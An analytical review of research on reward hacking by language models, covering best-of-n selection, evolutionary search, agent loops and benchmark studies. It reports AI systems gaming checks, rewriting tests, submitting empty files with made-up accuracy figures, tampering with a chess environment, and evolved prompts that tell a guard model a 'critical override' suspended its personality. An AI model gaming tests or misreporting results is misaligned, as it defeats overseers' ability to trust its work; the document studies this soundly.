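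A rule-bending character that a language model imitates has the scruples of some human. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that a system that learns by imitation isn't ruthless by default because the people it imitates aren't. By contrast, algorithms that search for whatever maximizes an objective turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". David spoils Linda's reference but doesn't poison her, although that would also remove a rival. A system that ranked actions only by his chance of getting the job would have no reason to rule out poison.

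The character's skill is roughly human too, but human skill varies widely. A model trained on text by tax lawyers and security researchers can imitate people who find loopholes for a living, and it can do so in every conversation at once. These people vary as much in their scruples as in their skill, and a prompt can lead the model to imitate the least scrupulous of them.

Because the behavior depends on the prompt, adding a sentence about honest engineers may be enough to prevent most exploits, and this is easy for developers to try. But a rude user, or a file in which an earlier programmer cheated, may be enough to cause them.

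A character inferred from a transcript also may not last. In the invented example, six honest choices bring the chance of an exploit back below its starting point, and a new conversation starts afresh. The character can persist if an agent keeps notes, because the agent rereads the evidence about its character whenever it opens them. Training can also make a character last, as the fine-tuned models kept their traits in every new conversation. Outcome-based training can make exploitation more common in the same lasting way. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the later model exploited flawed tasks 32% to 170% more often.

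In practice the two sources mix, because developers apply outcome-based training to models that already know many characters. Marks and colleagues consider how such training might select among characters without giving any of them a new goal. Suppose that developers reward a model for answering knowledgeably but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would mislead the user without lying, because it really wouldn't know. In the same way, a model could learn to switch to a rule-bender whenever honest work fails the tests, so that the score would determine which character it plays even though each character has human scruples.

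One experiment suggests that post-training can affect more than the Assistant's own words. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin, planning to ask a question about dice if it lands heads and to request a program for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They then had models continue the user's message, which required predicting how the coin landed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and it favored the more agreeable task in many variants of the test. Its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability.

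So the tuned model's forecast leaned toward the result the Assistant would prefer, which made it somewhat less accurate. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. The base model gave even odds, which is weak evidence that pretraining alone doesn't create such a bias.

### Predicting the output of a dangerous AI

The limits of human skill and scruples apply only while the most likely author is human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) studies how people might safely use a very capable model that only predicts, and examines what happens when the most likely author is an AI. It compares a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 with the same request in 2022. In 1990 the most likely players were human grandmasters, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly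 came from a computer. As AI systems improve, a model asked for excellent work in any field becomes more likely to predict the work of an AI, and that AI may have aims of its own.

Their main example is a request for a full solution to the alignment problem, dated one year in the future. People are unlikely to produce one so soon, so the model's prediction has to account for other ways such a document could exist. For example, a deceptive AI could have written it to manipulate readers. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI will exist, and the AI would certainly publish the document. If the chance that people would produce it is 1 in 10,000, the chance that the AI is the author is about 91%. If the request is instead for something people would produce half the time, that chance is only 0.2%. The reasoning is the same as in the updating example, but the evidence is now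 the quality of the work the user requests.

A model can try to act as a malign superintelligence would without having seen one in its training data or being as capable as one. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does his best to act the same way. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, even though he has only human abilities.

The paper considers several remedies and finds problems with most of them. Users could ask about a nearer date, which leaves less time for a dangerous AI to appear but makes a human solution even less likely. They could describe a world in which a disaster has stopped chip production, but that doesn't help if the model assigns some probability to a dangerous AI that already exists and could fake whatever the prompt describes. Users could also split the work into many modest requests, but if each one carries an independent risk $p$ of a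 dangerous prediction, they can expect to get one after about $1/p$ requests. Developers could remove all AI-written text from the training data, although an AI could still persuade people to write what it wants. The simplest remedy is to use the model only to predict work that people could plausibly have done, but this gives up much of the reason for building a more capable model.

For most of this discussion, Hubinger and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that reading such an output would always be fatal. The danger also depends on a model treating its prompt as evidence about the real world, which the models they tried mostly didn't do. When asked for text from the future, GPT-3.5 tended to write like someone in the present.

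Today's assistant models already predict an AI character, but the kind of AI is still open. Fiction offers some bad examples. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They think it extremely unlikely that anything in post-training had encouraged that goal. Bengio and colleagues propose that a predictor treat human text as claims that someone made, so that it has no character to continue. Developers who want an assistant need a character, and the results of Tice and colleagues suggest that they can improve it by adding better examples of AIs to the training data.

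## Search by outcome added around a model

A system that tries many of a language model's outputs and keeps the one with the best result can return dishonest programs most of the time, even if the model writes one only once in 200 attempts. Four common arrangements add this kind of search outside the model, although the argument about loopholes assumes that nothing does.

| Arrangement | What it searches | What scores the candidates | Where a loophole can enter |
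|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | Separate outputs for one request | A test or a reward model | A rare output that fools the scorer |
| Evolutionary search | Programs adapted from earlier high scorers | An evaluator that runs each program | An exploit that survives and becomes the starting point for later programs |
| Agent loop with feedback | Successive drafts or actions | Error messages, test results or a judge's comments | A draft that fixes the feedback and not the problem |
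| A person who tries suggestions | The model's answers | Whether the problem seems to go away | A method that the person doesn't inspect |

### Picking the best of many samples

Best-of-n sampling requests n outputs from a model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose a model passes a hard test honestly in 0.1% of samples and by a trick in 0.5%, and a scaffold returns any sample that passes. The chance that at least one sample passes is $1 - 0.994^n$, and each passing sample has a five in six chance of being a trick.

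| Samples | Chance of returning a program that passes | Chance of returning a trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 45% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 83% |

The model is the same in every row. Its ratio of tricks to honest passes matters more than how often it writes a trick. If the same model passed an easier test honestly half the time, tricks would make up only 1% of the programs that pass. On the hard test, even if training made tricks ten times rarer, they would still make up a third of the programs that pass.

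Scores that vary by degree can make this worse. If every trick outscores every honest program, the scaffold returns a trick whenever the batch contains one. A batch of 1,000 samples contains one 99.3% of the time.

Suppose the 0.5% consists of five different tricks, each with a rate of 0.1%. If the developers notice one and fix the test to reject it, tricks still make up 80% of the programs that pass. After four such fixes, the share is 50%. After the fifth, it is zero, but the chance of finding any passing program in 1,000 samples drops to 63%. An observer would see the system switch to another trick each time one is blocked, although the model gets no information about the fixes and the scaffold only runs the test.

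Researchers often measure how far selection moves a system's outputs from those of the original model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability after selection and its probability before. To calculate it for best-of-n, let $u$ be an output's rank among everything the model might write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two outputs tie, the best of n samples has rank $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$, and the divergence is

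$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, that comes to 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. When outputs tie, as they do on a pass-or-fail test, the formula gives an upper limit. The actual divergence in the example with 1,000 samples is about 5.1.

The density $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so selecting from $n$ samples can make an output at most $n$ times more likely. If a model writes some elaborate exploit once in a billion samples, a scaffold that draws 1,000 samples will return it at most once in a million requests. A system that plans has no such limit, because it can work out an exploit that it would almost never write by chance. This supports the weaker claim that systems which don't rank by consequences use milder loopholes.

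Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the cost of such selection in 2022. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models to approximate it, and picked the best of n samples by the approximate score. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the curves fitted

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the approximate reward model. As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.3. The true score then peaks at about 43 samples, and at 1,000 samples it has lost a fifth of its gain.

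More recent work treats this as a form of reward hacking that needs no training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it by a threshold of selection strength above which the true reward falls while the approximate reward and the divergence keep rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same pattern and cites earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

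Taking fewer samples helps when the scorer is a reward model, because the true score peaks and then falls as more samples are taken. It doesn't help in the same way with a pass-or-fail test, because going from 1,000 samples to ten reduces tricks and honest solutions in the same proportion.

### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, starts with a few simple programs and has a language model write variations on them. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores each new program. The higher-scoring programs are then used as starting points for the next round. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on several.

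In most of these runs, each program was itself a search routine. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and it was scored on the quality of what it found. Both the routine and the process that evolved the routines could therefore end up exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. One source was evaluators that checked a condition only at selected points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the evaluator checks it only at grid points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass.

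Search can also favor programs that score well without fully following the instructions, even when no trick is involved. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt called for a method that works on a square grid of any size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length was a perfect square. One evolved program found the best possible tiling for all of those grids but had uneven results on other sizes.

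Two of the experiments let the evolved programs call cheap language models, and both led to more obvious loopholes. In the first, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 points for a correct guess, lost 1 point each time it looked up the function's value at some input, and lost 10 points each time it asked a simple question of an "oracle", a model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. After a while, the evolved programs phrased their questions so that the oracle would sometimes repeat the formula, and the best programs became those that got it to do so fastest. Georgiev and colleagues closed this loophole by limiting the oracle to "yes" and "no". The programs then had to rely on a model that often answered wrongly, and they did less well than the researchers had hoped.

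The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind door A. The prizes are 0, 100 and 110 dollars, and the player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that always wins 110 dollars if the guards follow their rules. The strategy averaged only 83 dollars, because the cheap models that played the guards made mistakes on questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether this is true, would you say yes?"

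Clearer wording raised the average to 94 dollars. Later programs told the guard to answer as if it were the truthful one, which earned 98. The next step was to tell the guard that a system error required it to act as the truthful one, which earned 103. The final version told the guard that a critical override had suspended its personality, and this won 110 dollars in all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

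Each of these questions is a small change from an earlier one, as the nearest-unblocked-strategy effect would suggest, although an unreliable guard, rather than a rule, blocked the honest route. The language model apparently added a search of its own by forecasting what would work, and the evolutionary loop then selected the forecasts that came true. Comments in the evolved code describe the guards as the bottleneck, and at one point the system proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules. In the function game, the loop could have found the leak without any such plan, since a question that produced a leak by chance would also have scored well.

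### Fast code that skips the work

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics chips. A kernel had to give the same output as a reference program, and the search favored the fastest. Sakana AI claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common code, but outsiders could not confirm this. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company then admitted the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI apologized and said it would revise its paper.

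The tasks came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains how an exploit of this general type can work. The evaluation code reads the kernel's output from memory that the reference program has also used. A kernel that does nothing leaves the reference program's answer there, so it appears correct and very fast. Other models wrote a real kernel but never called it, or moved the computation to where the timer didn't measure it. The lab adds that when it patches known exploits, new ones appear that are often harder to detect.

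Seven months later, researchers at Sakana AI published a more careful version, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their evolutionary system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the kernels that exploited these flaws had seemed to run 50 to 120 times faster than the reference.

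Speed is a particularly risky score because a kernel that skips the computation can run faster than any kernel that performs it. This case therefore resembles the one in which a single trick in the batch is enough. The loop may also spread a trick from round to round. In the system that Lange and colleagues describe, each prompt includes up to five kernels that passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel that passed by using a trick can therefore appear last, as the example to improve on, and the language model may copy its method without being retrained.

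Lange and colleagues responded with a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions. They also had language models look for errors in each kernel before running it. These checkers were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, which makes them useful as a filter but too weak to be the only safeguard. On the stricter benchmark, the best kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as the standard code.

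### Loops that feed results back to the model

An agent loop shows the model the result of each attempt before the model makes the next one. The model's parameters stay fixed, but each result changes its context, which changes the probability that it will try a trick.

Suppose that the model from the first example has a constant 0.1% chance of passing honestly, but that each failure report doubles its chance of passing by a trick, from 0.5% to 1%, then 2%, and so on. Within eight attempts, it would pass by a trick 82% of the time. A scaffold that drew eight independent samples and returned any that passed would return a trick only 4% of the time, and it would need about 680 samples to match the loop's rate. The doubling is invented, but some increase is plausible. People often start to cut corners after repeated failures, and a model that continues a transcript of failures may do the same.

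A loop can also exploit errors in how its output is judged. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model revised an essay while another scored each version. In such a loop, the scores can keep rising while the essay, as people judge it, stops improving or gets worse. The study found less of this with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. That trend might not continue, because a stronger model is a better judge but may also be better at writing whatever the judge overrates.

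Alexander Pan and colleagues had described the same effect earlier in 2024, in agents that respond to feedback from their surroundings. In one experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote social media posts to get more engagement, and the posts became more toxic. Nobody had asked for toxicity or rewarded the model for it in training, and only the feedback loop connected the posts to their results.

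Longer loops seem to make loophole-seeking more common. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzed thousands of runs in which agents built on three leading models tried to improve code over many steps. The agents could see one set of tests, and the researchers hid another, more realistic set. The code improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones in 73.8% of the runs on KernelBench and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The rate rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100.

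These figures probably overstate loophole-seeking, because an agent can improve code on visible tests but not hidden ones by overfitting it to the visible examples, without using any exploit. Still, the rate rose with the number of steps, as one would expect from selection by outcome. The researchers also had agents stop and criticize their own work. This cut the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench settings, had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and sometimes increased the rate.

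The harm a loop can do depends on how often its scorer has a gap. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Given only the task description, leading models could game the checks on 323 of them, or 16%. As a remedy, the paper proposes applying the same kind of search to the scorer, in a loop that alternates between attacking a check and repairing it.

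### A person who runs whatever works

Someone who asks a chatbot for a fix, tries it, and asks again if it fails is doing best-of-n sampling by hand, scoring each fix by whether the problem seems to go away. If the problem is an error message, code that suppresses the message scores as well as code that corrects the fault.

Unlike a test, a person can read an answer before using it. Suppose a programmer inspects every passing program in the first example and rejects nine out of ten tricks. Tricks then make up 33% of what she accepts, down from 83%. The rate is still high for such a careful reader because honest solutions to the problem are so rare. She also can't try 1,000 programs in an afternoon, so she will often find no program to accept.

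A 2022 forum post, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, describes a more extreme, hypothetical result of running a model's answers. The model is a text predictor that has no goals, remembers nothing between queries, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that would query the model for a list of ideas, query it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

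The user in the story declines to run the program. If she ran it, it might crash or place unwanted orders. But one of the queries might also return code that improves the program, and later queries might add a record of past results or shut down less efficient copies. In the post's account, the program around the model could then evolve into a system that relentlessly pursues paperclips, even though every call still goes to the same model, which has no goals.

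The author concludes that the danger comes from "optimality", meaning very good answers to broad questions, and that agents are just the most convenient way to turn such answers into effects. The model wrote the program because it was a good answer. Later, the user forbids the model to call itself, since that would make it an agent. It replies that the most effective method is to have another model write the code. This is the nearest unblocked strategy, even though the model is assumed to have no goals.

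Even so, the model isn't a clear counterexample to the claim that loophole-seeking requires ranking options by their consequences. It was asked for the best way to reach a result, so to answer well it had to compare methods by what they would achieve. The author accepts in a closing note that the choice to write code involved some consequentialism, because the model considered what the program would do. Karnofsky's tool also ranks options by their results only because the user asked it to.

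### Objections to the story

One commenter on the post argues that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. For example, an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is only a number on paper, even if the equipment needed to get it might be dangerous. The author agrees that the number is safe, but says this is because the question allows so little freedom. The shortest program that would get the measurement made, by contrast, might do almost anything in the process. This exchange improves the thesis by narrowing the danger from good answers in general to good answers that are plans, in domains with many possible methods. Arbital's requirement of a rich domain is much the same condition.

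Another critic objects to separating agency from the power to optimize. The critic argues that real plans need continual thought while somebody carries them out, so it is misleading to imagine adding agency to a finished plan. The author answers that the system in the story doesn't plan everything in advance. It produces each step on request, and being able to think of a good next step is different from being something that acts on it. That reply seems right for scaffolds. In AlphaEvolve, for example, the language model proposes one change at a time, and ordinary code runs the changes and chooses among them.

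The same critic says, fairly, that the post reads more like a story than an argument. The post gives no probability estimates, and the runaway version needs a long series of successes from untested code. Someone else asks how a model with no concept of itself could notice that it is part of a larger agent. The author answers that earlier calls can write this into the prompt, and the model only has to continue the text sensibly. That would explain one step, but not why the whole series would be likely.

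Another comment considers a user who wisely doesn't run the program. The commenter writes that if such a model exists, "someone is going to run that code", and someone could build a tool that does so at the press of a button. The author didn't want readers to conclude only that they shouldn't run code from neural networks, since text can influence the world in many other ways. But the commenter was right that people would run code written by models. Coding agents routinely run the programs they write, and users choose them because they do.

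### The model or the whole system

Whether these cases refute the argument depends on whether it is about the model alone or the whole system. The argument can be true of a model alone and still be of little practical help. In the first example, the model gains nothing from a trick and writes one once in 200 attempts, but users of the system get a trick in response to 83% of their requests.

As with exploits that training selected, the argument is more convincing when applied to the whole system, including any code or person that scores outputs or chooses among them. A scaffold that keeps programs because they passed a test ranks them by consequences, so the loopholes it finds are the kind the argument predicts. Best-of-n sampling with a reward model that only reads the text uses a local criterion instead, and its failures are like those of other gameable graders.

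Developers can measure how much of the search happens outside the model by keeping the samples the scaffold discards. If tricks make up 0.5% of all samples but 83% of those returned, selection accounts for nearly all the difference. If tricks become common among the raw samples as a loop continues, the model is responding to its context and may be planning. A safety test of single responses only would miss both effects.

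Which repair is likely to work also depends on whether the tricks come from selection or from the model itself. If selection is responsible, retraining the model helps only as far as it improves the ratio of honest passes to tricks, and a better test may do more for less effort. But a model that forecasts which wording will fool a guard may just treat a better test as a new problem to solve. Bengio and colleagues' design leaves any search to scaffold code that people can audit, so it would at least show developers whether selection or the model is responsible.

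## How often differently trained models use loopholes

Researchers can test the argument about loopholes by counting how often differently trained models use them. A model trained only to predict text should use loopholes about as often as the people it imitates, which is rarely on most tasks. Preference tuning on single replies should add little to that rate, apart from tricks that fool the judge. Outcome-based reinforcement learning should raise the rate wherever a loophole earned reward during training. The weak claim requires only that the rates follow this order, but the strong claim requires that the first two kinds of model never use loopholes.

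Comparing how often models use loopholes can show whether outcome-based training makes loophole use more common, and the best comparisons follow one model through its training. But rates alone aren't enough to tell whether a model forecast any outcomes, since a habit that training selected may produce the same behavior.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a customer service bot is supposed to give every customer a link to rate it, and the researchers measure how much more often it omits the link when the customer is angry. In another, a model has to log confirmed sales but can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones. Three settings involve coding or command-line work. Two of these are programming problems in which one test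 can be passed only with a wrong answer. In the third, the model has to complete several tasks, one with an empty description, and has information that the checker mainly tests the format of the answers.

The researchers tested four pairs of open models in these settings: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two stages of Olmo 3. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited the tasks more often in every pair, by 32% for Olmo and by 56% to 170% for the others. Averaged over the models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. It rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

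Olmo's increase was probably small because its earlier version had already learned to imitate reasoning from models trained on outcomes. Its training data included reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, both of which had been through reinforcement learning.

The large increase in exploitation on the coding tasks may partly reflect greater skill. In the two programming settings, a model counts as exploiting the task only if its program passes every test, including the wrong one, so it has to solve the problem properly and add a special case for the wrong test. A weaker model that tried this would often fail one of the ordinary tests and count as honest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also observed that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the data entry task to exploit it. The 43% increase is probably a better guide to how much the models' tendency to exploit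 tasks grew, because most of the other settings require little skill to exploit.

A further experiment varied how much the models reasoned before acting. All six models tested at both high and low effort exploited loopholes more at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But the two Claude models exploited loopholes at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other setting, which is odd if loophole use depends on working out the consequences in writing. These models could have had a habit of special-casing that a little reasoning suppressed, though a network can also forecast consequences without writing anything down.

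### How a rare cheat becomes common

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed small open models through two stages of training. For each problem, the model was given some numbers and a target, and had to write an arithmetic expression that used every number once and reached the target. It returned two files, one with its answer and one with the test, so it could pass by solving the problem, changing the target or rewriting the test. Training rewarded passing the test. The researchers separately checked the arithmetic against the original problem and counted a pass with a wrong answer as a hack.

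When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly, only two of eight models learned to hack. The other six got better at arithmetic.

They then added a stage of imitation before the reinforcement learning, fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed its test, so about 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after this fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, however, Qwen2.5-7B hacked 96% of the problems, although it had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone.

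This result fits the argument better than most, because the behavior stayed rare under imitation and became dominant under selection by outcome. Such selection can work even when the behavior starts out very rare. If one training step covers 32 problems with eight attempts at each, a model that cheats once in a thousand attempts will cheat about once every four steps, and each time the reward will make cheating a little more likely.

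When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the examples, the same reinforcement learning produced almost no hacking in Qwen2.5-7B, which eventually solved about 78% of the problems without hacking. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, even when the examples included hacks. Outcome-based training on a flawed test therefore did not produce hacking in every model.

The imitation stage also seems to have affected which trick the models used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test to accept anything, as some of o4-mini's examples had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

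The cheating spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, an AI monitor judged what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after both stages, and for Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after the imitation stage to 17% after reinforcement learning. On these problems the models mostly wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of rewriting the test, so they had learned something more general than a single trick. The monitor's agreement with human annotators was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are less certain than those from the arithmetic task.

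### Sensitivity to what the grader rewards

A model that uses loopholes more often after training could still be acting purely out of habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this more directly by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents saying that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

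| Version of o3 | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two columns in how often the model broke promises grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A model that broke promises out of habit would do so about equally often in both, so the late version was adjusting its behavior to what it expected the grader to reward. This is close to ranking actions by their consequences, with the grader's score as the preferred result. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more inclined to follow graders over users or developers, while comparisons that didn't involve a grader changed much less.

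Breaking a promise isn't the same as using a loophole, and the researchers had planted the false beliefs. The documents also made honesty more prominent, which may be why both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than the version without documents. Still, this is some of the strongest evidence that outcome-based training can make models respond to expected reward, in addition to strengthening particular tricks.

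Training a model specifically to hack had a similar effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average before this training and by 86 points after it.

### Finished models from different developers

Comparisons between finished models cover more systems but control fewer variables. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task could be solved honestly but also had shortcuts. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers in a directory that wasn't mentioned in the task description, and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work and saw that the script never opened the model file the task asked for. R1-Zero then submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

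The table shows how often some of the models used such an exploit on standard tasks and on harder variants, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve without them.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
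| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and pretraining. Thaman describes V3's later training as mostly supervised finetuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. He also reports a higher exploit rate for R1-Zero in each of the four task families, but those figures cannot come from the sample sizes he gives. Each family had ten instances of six steps, or 60 observations, so the lowest possible rate above zero is 1.7%. He lists rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3, and a rate of 0.4% would require at least 223 observations. R1-Zero's four rates, from 12.1% to 15.8%, don't match any whole number of exploits out of 60 either.

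The overall confidence intervals are more believable. They are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, about what 2 and 38 exploits in 275 observations would give. Thaman's design has 240 separately scored steps and 35 chains of steps for each model, which also total 275. The intervals are far apart, so the difference between the models is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size and the breakdown by family are unreliable.

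All 13 models used exploits more often on the harder variants, where honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. V3's exploit rate rose proportionally more than R1-Zero's, so the ratio of R1-Zero's rate to V3's fell from about 23 to about six. A model may therefore cheat rarely on easy tasks only because honest solutions are easier to find. Thaman acknowledges that the increases for the two Claude models were not statistically significant individually, but the pattern across all 13 models was clear.

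Thaman points to the same ordering at other companies, since o3 uses loopholes much more often than GPT-4o. His Anthropic comparison is less convincing. He treats Claude 3.7 Sonnet as more focused on reinforcement learning for reasoning than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 is a later model and also a reasoning model. Its low rate seems to have more to do with better training than with less outcome-based training.

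The chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research (2025) found a sharper split. As Kouremetis and colleagues summarize it, the researchers set models against an opponent too strong for them, and some reasoning models tampered with the game's environment without any hint. The reasoning model o3 did this in 88% of runs. The chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when nudged. The argument predicts this ordering, but the task left almost no honest way to win, which probably made the gap much wider than it would be in ordinary work.

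### Falling rates among Claude models

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found no significant trend in loophole use over time across all the models tested, and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. If outcome-based training always made models more prone to exploit tasks, loophole use should have risen with each new generation. The benchmark has 154 hard programming problems, and the agent can read and edit the test files, so it can easily copy the answers or change the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked ordinary problems unusually often for its ability, and later Claude models did so less.

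In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs on tasks prone to reward hacking, but only 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Gabor and colleagues cite these figures from the 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic didn't publish the tasks or explain in detail how the classifier worked, so outsiders can't check the size of the drop.

Gabor and colleagues caution that they tested every model on the same problems. Newer models solve more of these problems honestly, but they may still hack on harder tasks. Thaman's results on harder variants make this plausible.

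Claude models also look much less restrained in Kouremetis and colleagues' study of hacking challenges. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 21 of 22 models tried to cheat at least once, usually by searching the web for published solutions. Anthropic's six models tried to cheat on 44.2% of tasks, the highest rate for any developer, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 65.2%. Under the strictest instructions, the rate fell to 6.5% for Anthropic's models overall and to zero for Opus 4.8.

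Part of this contrast depends on what counts as "cheating". The agents had a search tool and, at first, no rule against looking up solutions. A model could reasonably have thought that any method was allowed, although a user who wanted to measure its skill would object. The drop under explicit rules suggests that the newer Claude models follow a prohibition well when given one, but it doesn't show that they infer a task's purpose without one.

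Other tests with stated rules have still found cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. In Kouremetis and colleagues' challenges, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without a warning and 8.7% with the strictest warning.

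### Models before outcome-based training

The strong claim depends on what models do before anyone rewards them for outcomes. The evidence on this is thinner, because most of the "before" models in these studies had already been through instruction tuning and often some reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had reinforcement learning after its supervised finetuning.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined errors that a small instruction-tuned coding model already made. He trained it on 250 Python tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests accepted many more wrong programs. In an audit of all 2,821 suspicious passes, about 48% were genuine bugs.

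The share of rewarded programs that were wrong reached its long-run level within the first few training steps and did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. On new problems, the model trained with the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other model. Two other small models gave broadly similar results, and for one the share of wrong programs fell.

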